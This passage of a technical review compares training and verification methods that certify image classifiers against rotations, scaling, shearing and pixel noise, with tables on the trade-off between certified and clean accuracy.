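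| Transformation range | No geometric training, FGV | No geometric training, Super-DeepG | CGT, CNN7, FGV | CGT, WideResNet, FGV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation 5° | 10 | 18 | 13.1 | 17.4 |
| Scaling 2% | 35 | 36 | 15.2 | 21.3 |
| Shearing 2% | 47 | 48 | 18.7 | 25.7 |
| Clean accuracy | 59 | 59 | 26–27 | 32–36 |

For rotation, the difference between 18% and 13.1% is within sampling error, since an estimate of 18% from 100 pictures has a standard error of almost 4 points, and there is no difference from the WideResNet. For scaling and shearing, the network without geometric training leads by 15 to 29 points, which is far more than chance would produce in a sample of this size.

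FGV alone accounts for nearly all of this lead. It certified 47% of the pictures against shearing, one point fewer than Super-DeepG and 28 points more than it certified for the CNN7 trained on FGV's bounds. This took about 40,000 splits and 9 seconds per picture, compared with 2,000 splits and 0.17 seconds for the CGT network. A loose verifier therefore does not always need a network trained for it, though the CIFAR-10 networks of 2019, on which FGV levelled off at about 24%, suggest that it sometimes does.

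It is unclear how the winning network acquired its robustness. Cohen and colleagues describe it only as a pre-trained network from the 2024 edition of VNN-COMP, the verification competition, without specialised geometric training. They do not say whether its training included pixel noise. Training on interval bounds alone is unlikely, because it gave a clean accuracy of only 25.4% in the Tiny ImageNet comparison by De Palma and colleagues. Ordinary training, PGD and a mixture of PGD and interval training are all possible, although the best mixed method in that comparison reached a clean accuracy of only 38.7%. The result is a serious objection to the claim that certified training is generally more effective, but it can't be counted as a success for PGD.

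### Mixing PGD with interval losses

PGD finds a loss below the true worst case, and interval propagation gives one above it. A family of methods trains on a loss between the two, though its developers have so far tested it mainly on pixel noise. De Palma and colleagues call a loss expressive if it rises continuously from the PGD loss to the interval loss as a parameter $\omega$ goes from 0 to 1. They propose three simple losses of this kind.

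Let $m_{\text{PGD}}$ be the correct class's lead on the noisy picture that PGD finds, $m_{\text{int}}$ the lower bound from interval propagation, and $\ell_{\text{PGD}}$ and $\ell_{\text{int}}$ the corresponding losses. The example in the table has two classes, a lead of 1 under PGD, a bound of −5 and a weight of $\omega = 0.1$:

| Method | Training loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| PGD alone | $\ell_{\text{PGD}}$ | 0.31 |
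| Exp-IBP | $\ell_{\text{PGD}}^{\,1-\omega}\;\ell_{\text{int}}^{\,\omega}$ | 0.41 |
| CC-IBP | loss at the lead $(1-\omega)\,m_{\text{PGD}}+\omega\,m_{\text{int}}$ | 0.51 |
| MTL-IBP | $(1-\omega)\,\ell_{\text{PGD}}+\omega\,\ell_{\text{int}}$ | 0.78 |
| Intervals alone | $\ell_{\text{int}}$ | 5.01 |

SABR, an earlier method, compromises between PGD training and interval-bound training in a different way. It runs PGD to find a harmful noisy picture, then propagates intervals for a small box around that picture instead of the full noise range. The smaller the box, the closer the loss is to PGD's. This loss is not an upper bound on the worst-case loss, since the most harmful picture may lie outside the box, but a verifier still checks the finished network over the full range.

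The gain from mixing depends on the noise radius. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, De Palma and colleagues report 63.2% certified accuracy for MTL-IBP, compared with 56.2% for the best published result from intervals alone. At 8/255, the figures are 35.4% and 35.0%. At the smaller radius, the best weight on the interval loss was below 0.01, so MTL-IBP trained almost entirely on the PGD loss. *CTBENCH* (2024), a library and benchmark for certified training, notes that a further refinement at this radius is to run the PGD attack over a larger range of noise than the proof covers.

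Kaulen and colleagues question how much of the reported progress is real. They gave IBP, CROWN-IBP (which uses linear bounds for part of the calculation), SABR and MTL-IBP the same search budget of 300 training runs per benchmark. The two older methods, IBP and CROWN-IBP, did much better than earlier papers had reported. At a radius of 8/255, all four performed broadly similarly. At smaller radii, SABR did best when the priority was clean accuracy, and MTL-IBP did best when it was certified accuracy. They also found that choosing settings on the test images, a common practice, makes results look better than they are.

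Their findings may not extend beyond pixel noise, as Kaulen and colleagues warn. The adaptation to transformations is nevertheless simple to write down. Replacing the augmentation term in CGT's loss with a PGD loss gives

$$(1-\omega)\,\max_{\delta}\;\ell\big(f(g_x(\kappa)+\delta),c\big)\;+\;\omega\,\ell\big(\hat f(g_x([\kappa-\nu,\kappa+\nu])),c\big),$$

where $\delta$ stays within the pixel intervals that FGV has already computed. This would combine all three ingredients, random transformations, worst-case noise and the verifier's bounds. Yang and colleagues point out that other certified training losses, such as CROWN-IBP's, could use their geometric intervals in the same way. There seems to be no published test of the PGD version.

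Such a test would be most promising on CIFAR-10, where the geometric intervals are narrow, because mixing helped most at small noise radii. Verification could take too long, however. The main results for mixed losses rely on branching, which splits unstable ReLUs into cases, and Kaulen and colleagues needed 208 hours to verify their MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 even with a limit of 100 seconds per picture. A proof against a transformation may require splitting its parameter range into hundreds or thousands of pieces per picture, and branching on each piece would rarely be practical. Branching isn't always necessary, since the three mixed losses beat earlier published results on Tiny ImageNet even with verifiers that need less computation.

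### Other kinds of image change

Certified training against noise may also improve robustness to transformations. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) presents CURE, which trains against noise measured in several norms at once, and reports significantly better robustness to geometric changes and altered patches. CURE does not use the pixel intervals of a particular transformation, so it is closer to DiffAI with a wider range of noise than to CGT.

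Some image changes, such as bias fields (smooth variations in brightness across a picture), are easier to enclose than rotations. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) included a benchmark that expresses a bias field as a fully connected layer added in front of a CIFAR-10 network. The layer has 16 inputs, one for each parameter of the bias field. The verifier can treat the combined network like any other, so it doesn't need to enclose the pictures separately. An interval loss could use the same layer during training, but the benchmark only tests verifiers.

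Blur is harder, because its formula contains operations that most verifiers do not support. *veriFIRE* (2026), a case study on a wildfire detector, trains a second network to imitate the manufacturer's blur formula and places it in front of the detector. This second network's four inputs are two position offsets, the spread of the blur and the brightness of the target. A proof about the combined network applies to the real blur only as far as the imitation matches it. The developers consider the difference negligible compared with the sensor's own noise. CGT could handle blur directly, since its loss works for any change whose effect on each pixel has a computable interval. Yang and colleagues name Gaussian blur and colour changes as candidates.

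Most recent work does not address training. Durand and colleagues, who verified networks against camera movements in 2026, state that they consider only pre-trained models. Super-DeepG introduces a new verifier but no new training method.

### Which approach suits which task

CGT suits transformation ranges with several parameters, where the number of splits multiplies and each verifier run must take very little computation. It also suits developers who retrain often and want to verify a full test set each time. Its intervals should be as narrow as the proof allows, because excess width lowers clean accuracy. CGT needs more memory than PGD, 236 megabytes against 83 on CIFAR-10. This is trivial for small networks, but the Tiny ImageNet WideResNet required 34 gigabytes and four graphics cards.

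PGD with augmentation is the better starting point for a single rotation, scaling or shearing, where verification using linear constraints with narrow splits now takes at most a few seconds per picture. Developers can also switch to a more precise verifier later and prove more cases without retraining, which matters when an existing network would be costly to replace. They should use interval bounds for the proof only if a trial run shows that they work on that network.

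Interval training with a noise box is a reasonable substitute for CGT when the network must also withstand pixel noise, or when no software can compute the transformation's own intervals. The mixed losses are worth trying if few splits are enough and a precise verifier is available, but for geometric transformations this advice is extrapolated from results on pixel noise.

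## What certified robustness costs in clean accuracy

Training for robustness can lower a network's clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on unmodified images. The loss can come from the random transformations, the worst-case noise or certified training. One can separate these effects by training the same network design in several ways and comparing the clean accuracies.

### One design, four kinds of training

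Yang and colleagues, who developed CGT, also reported clean accuracies when they compared four training methods. All four methods used randomly transformed images, with shifts on MNIST and rotations of up to 10 degrees on CIFAR-10.

| Training | MNIST, clean % | CIFAR-10, clean % | CIFAR-10, points below augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 99.4 | 83.7 | – |
| CGT | 99.2 | 80.5 | 3.2 |
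| PGD and augmentation | 99.4 | 76.7 | 7.0 |
| Intervals and augmentation | 98.5 | 62.2 | 21.5 |

Adding PGD training with a radius of 2/255 to augmentation lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 7 points. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error is only about half a point, though a second training run might give a somewhat different drop. Balunovic and colleagues combined the same two methods, using the same design and rotations, but reached only 71.2%. A larger radius could explain the further 5.5-point gap, but the published descriptions don't give the radius.

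In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how PGD training against pixel noise alone affects clean accuracy. At a radius of about 8/255, the training lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.8% to 83.5%. On MNIST, with a radius of 0.1, clean accuracy rose from 99.2% to 99.3%.

The effect of augmentation itself on clean accuracy is harder to determine, because the CIFAR-10 comparison has no network trained without rotations. On MNIST, augmentation with shifts did not lower clean accuracy in the six-way comparison of 2019. On ImageNet, Engstrom's group lost 10 points of clean accuracy with uniformly random rotations and shifts but none with worst-of-10 training, so the loss came from how they chose the transformations.

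The clean accuracy lost to certified training depended on the set of pictures that the training had to cover. Accuracy fell by 3 points with CGT's narrow intervals, less than with PGD training, and by 21 points with the much wider noise box, three times as much as with PGD. CGT's advantage depends on those narrow intervals. For rotation with shearing, the widest training interval in each picture averaged 0.028, compared with 0.0009 for rotation alone, and clean accuracy was only 70.1%. The rotations in that experiment were at most 2 degrees, so augmentation is unlikely to explain the lower accuracy.

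Clean accuracy hardly falls on MNIST. The largest drop in the table is 0.9 points, though this still raises the number of misclassified digits from 60 to about 150 in 10,000. A network can give up many of the features it might use and still recognise nearly all the digits, because they are easy to tell apart. A training method that barely lowers accuracy on MNIST may therefore lower it much more on photographs.

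### The two large networks of 2019

Balunovic and colleagues verified two large CIFAR-10 networks, ResNet-Tiny and ResNet-18, against rotations of up to 2 degrees. ResNet-Tiny was trained with PGD, and ResNet-18 was trained with DiffAI's certified training.

| | ResNet-Tiny, PGD | ResNet-18, DiffAI |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 312,000 | 558,000 |
| Clean accuracy | 83.8% | 40.2% |
| Certified share, linear constraints | 91.1% | 82.2% |
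| Certified accuracy, linear constraints | about 76% | about 33% |
| Certified share, intervals | 1.3% | 77.8% |
| Certified accuracy, intervals | about 1% | about 31% |

The networks' certified shares are 9 points apart, but they include only pictures that each network classifies correctly before any rotation. ResNet-18 misclassifies most pictures at that stage, and counting the misclassified pictures widens the gap to about 43 points. The certified accuracies are approximate because each is the certified share from a sample of pictures multiplied by the network's reported clean accuracy.

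ResNet-18 and ResNet-Tiny differ in both architecture and training, so the gap between them doesn't show how much DiffAI reduces clean accuracy. A larger network would normally be at least as accurate as a smaller one of the same family, so training is the more likely cause. DiffAI did have one clear benefit, but it matters only to someone who has to use a fast interval verifier. Under interval bounds, ResNet-18 kept most of its proofs, while ResNet-Tiny lost nearly all of them.

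### Settings that trade one accuracy for the other

A larger noise radius usually lowers clean accuracy. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a seven-layer network with PGD on CIFAR-10 and got a clean accuracy of 88.7% at a radius of 2/255 and 73.6% at 8/255. On MNIST, raising the radius from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered clean accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points.

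The weight $\omega$ of the worst-case loss works differently. It leaves the set of noisy or transformed pictures unchanged and determines how much errors on that set count. Suppose that training could produce either of two networks. Network A has an ordinary loss of 0.2 and a worst-case loss of 2.0, while network B has losses of 0.5 and 1.0. Their total losses are

$$A:\; 0.2 + 1.8\,\omega, \qquad B:\; 0.5 + 0.5\,\omega.$$

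Network B has the lower total when $\omega$ exceeds about 0.23. Below that value, network A is the better choice. It is more accurate on clean images but harder to certify.

Kaulen and colleagues found that this weight was among the most important settings for interval training against pixel noise. They restored the gradual change from ordinary to worst-case loss, which later work had dropped, and searched over the other settings. This raised CROWN-IBP's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by nearly 6 points over the best published result. For SABR, the size of the small box around the noisy picture had a similar influence. Training on a larger radius than the proof requires also shifted several methods towards higher certified accuracy.

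Because so many settings matter, Kaulen's group argues for comparing methods by their Pareto fronts. A method's Pareto front contains the networks for which neither clean nor certified accuracy can be raised without lowering the other. Most papers report only one network per method, which can make a method look better merely because its developers preferred a different balance between the two.

For CGT, the size of the training interval has the clearest effect. Yang and colleagues trained networks with five interval sizes and verified them all with the same splits. The last column is certified accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

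| Dataset and transformation range | Training interval, in split widths | Clean accuracy, % | Certified accuracy, % | Certified share, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rotation 2°, shearing 2% | 1 | 73.5 | 45.6 | 62 |
| | 1.5 | 71.8 | 49.8 | 69 |
| | 2 | 70.1 | 51.0 | 73 |
| | 2.5 | 69.8 | 51.7 | 74 |
| | 3 | 66.6 | 50.8 | 76 |
| Tiny ImageNet, scaling 2% | 1 | 28.5 | 9.4 | 33 |
| | 3 | 26.9 | 13.6 | 51 |
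| | 5 | 26.1 | 15.2 | 58 |
| | 7 | 25.4 | 16.0 | 63 |
| | 9 | 25.2 | 16.5 | 65 |

On both datasets, the first increase in the interval raised certified accuracy by 4.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by less than 2 points. Later increases gained much less. On CIFAR-10, the last increase lowered both accuracies, even though the certified share, which is the fraction of correctly classified pictures that the verifier certified, still rose. Tuning the interval by the certified share alone would therefore make it too large.

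To choose its intervals, the group first measured pixel widths, then trained on 80% of the training pictures and checked both accuracies on the other 20%. If either accuracy was too low, they reduced the interval and trained again. The same procedure could set the noise radius for PGD with augmentation, with a verifier running on a small part of the held-out pictures.

### Current figures for pixel noise

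Research on certified training has concentrated on pixel noise, so the best recent figures are for robustness to noise rather than to rotations or shifts. They show that certified training still lowers clean accuracy substantially. Two methods published in 2026 use distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher". In AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, the student learns to give noisy images the same class probabilities that a PGD-trained teacher gives the clean ones, while an interval loss tightens the student's bounds. CC-Dist, from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), trains the student to imitate the teacher's internal features instead.

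Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy and then certified accuracy, in percent. The MTL-IBP figures come from the 2025 version of CTBENCH.

| Method | CIFAR-10, radius 2/255 | CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, radius 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 27.7 |
| CC-Dist | 81.6 / 64.6 | 55.1 / 35.5 | 43.8 / 27.9 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |
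| SortNet | 67.7 / 56.9 | 54.8 / 40.4 | 25.7 / 18.2 |

On MNIST, AD-CERT reaches 99.3% clean accuracy and 98.5% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.1. SortNet, an older network whose design limits how fast its scores can change, still has the highest certified accuracy at a radius of 8/255. The CC-Dist paper calls such methods the unquestioned state of the art at that radius.

Distillation has improved clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by 4 to 8 points, but certified accuracy has risen by less than a point in all three columns. The ranking is also not final, because Kaulen and colleagues report that a better-tuned MTL-IBP improves both clean and certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by about 2%. If that means percentage points over the CTBENCH result, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is higher than AD-CERT's.

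Melis's group also compared each student with its teacher, which had the same architecture. On CIFAR-10, the student's clean accuracy was 9.5 points lower at 2/255 and 19.9 points lower at 8/255, but its accuracy under a strong attack was only 4.0 and 5.3 points lower. Most of the lost clean accuracy was therefore on images where the teacher was not robust. On MNIST, the student's clean accuracy was at most 0.6 points lower.

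In return, the students became verifiable. The group lists the teachers' certified accuracy as approximately zero because the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten pictures within 1,000 seconds each. Ten failures are also consistent with a true certified accuracy of up to about 26%.

### Steering angles

Certified training does not always make a network worse at its ordinary task. The steering experiment by Yang and colleagues, with rotations of up to 2 degrees, is an exception. The certified error is the larger of the average errors at the lowest and highest certified angles. All figures are in degrees:

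| Training | Mean error | Certified error | Average span of certified angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 6.07 | 97.56 | 180 |
| Augmentation and dropout | 4.85 | 96.65 | 178 |
| CGT | 5.36 | 8.05 | 5.43 |

CGT reduced the mean error by 0.7 degrees compared with plain augmentation. The group attributes plain augmentation's higher error to overfitting, in which a network learns details of its training pictures that don't carry over to new ones. Dropout, a standard remedy that switches off random neurons during training, reduced the error even further. Training on interval bounds seems to have had a similar effect, since it discourages a network from depending on tiny differences between pixels.

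CGT's clean error is still half a degree higher than that of the best ordinary network. That is a small increase compared with the reduction in certified error from about 97 degrees to 8. The group did not report a network trained with both CGT and dropout, so it is unclear whether the two improvements would add up.

### Whether the cost is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that some of the loss in clean accuracy may be inherent in the data. Like the later task by Tramèr and Boneh, their artificial task has one strong signal and many weak ones with mean $\eta y$ for the label $y=\pm1$. In their task, the strong signal equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise, while the average of the weak signals almost always has the same sign as $y$.

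When $p=0.95$, the strong signal is wrong in 5% of examples. A classifier that is right 99% of the time must be right on at least 80% of those, which requires following the weak signals against the strong one. Noise of radius $2\eta$ again reverses the weak signals, so an example with a correct strong signal looks exactly like an example of the other class with a wrong strong signal. The classifier then follows the weak signals at least 80% of the time and gets the answer wrong, so its accuracy under noise is at most about 19%.

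In general, a classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has an accuracy under this noise of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

More training data cannot remove this limit, because the same tradeoff applies even to a classifier built from the exact probabilities. A classifier that uses only the strong signal is 95% accurate with and without noise, so robustness lowers clean accuracy by about 4 points here.

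Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues reply that real image datasets are not like this. They measured the distance between two pictures as the largest difference in any one pixel. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest two pictures from different classes are 0.212 apart, while the usual noise radius is 0.031. On MNIST, the figures are 0.737 and 0.1. If all possible pictures of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, choosing the class that contains the nearest possible picture is both perfectly accurate and robust to noise of radius below $r$. A picture of a ship is at distance 0 from the ship class and at least $2r$ from every other class. The noise changes each distance by less than $r$, so the ship class remains the nearest.

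The rule requires knowing every possible picture of every class, so it proves that a robust and accurate classifier exists but does not show how to train one. Pictures outside the dataset may also be closer together than those in it, and the proof does not guarantee that a verifier could handle the resulting network. Still, the proof removes the main reason for thinking that robustness must reduce accuracy on these datasets.

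The group's training results support the view that current methods are at fault. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.8% of its training pictures, and about 93% under attack. On test pictures, the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. The network was therefore both accurate and robust on pictures it had seen, but much of this did not carry over to new ones. Adding dropout to PGD training on SVHN, the house-number dataset, raised clean accuracy from 91.7% to 93.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.2% to 57.9%. On CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points and left accuracy under attack about the same.

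More training data might also help, though the evidence is mixed. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) stresses that robust classifiers depend heavily on the amount of training data. But in an experiment by Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training gave higher clean accuracy than ordinary training when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, and lower clean accuracy as the training set grew. Ordinary training evidently benefited more from the extra images, at least up to the size of the standard datasets.

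The two arguments differ on whether the permitted change can make a picture of one class look like a typical picture of another. Rotating a picture of a ship by a few degrees does not make it look like a frog. If all rotated copies of a picture belong to the same class, a classifier can give them all the same label without getting any wrong. The reply by Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues therefore fits such transformations better than the argument that robustness inherently reduces clean accuracy.

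Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, prove that there is no trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy for groups of transformations when training data are unlimited. A group is a set of transformations in which combining any two gives another member and each has an inverse. Rotations through the full circle form a group, but rotations of up to 30 degrees do not, because two turns of 20 degrees make 40. Rotating a picture on a pixel grid also loses some detail, so the theorem applies only approximately to the ranges used in verification. In the same paper, robust training improved clean accuracy on SVHN, where the digits naturally vary in orientation.

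The result no longer holds when a transformation changes the class or removes the evidence for it. A 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, and a large shift can push an object out of the frame. Within smaller ranges, robustness to the transformation should not in itself reduce accuracy, but the noise added by PGD training and interval training does. Linear constraints and narrow splits allow a smaller noise radius, so they should reduce the accuracy loss below the 7 points measured on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues used only one radius per dataset for PGD with augmentation, so the size of that reduction is unknown.
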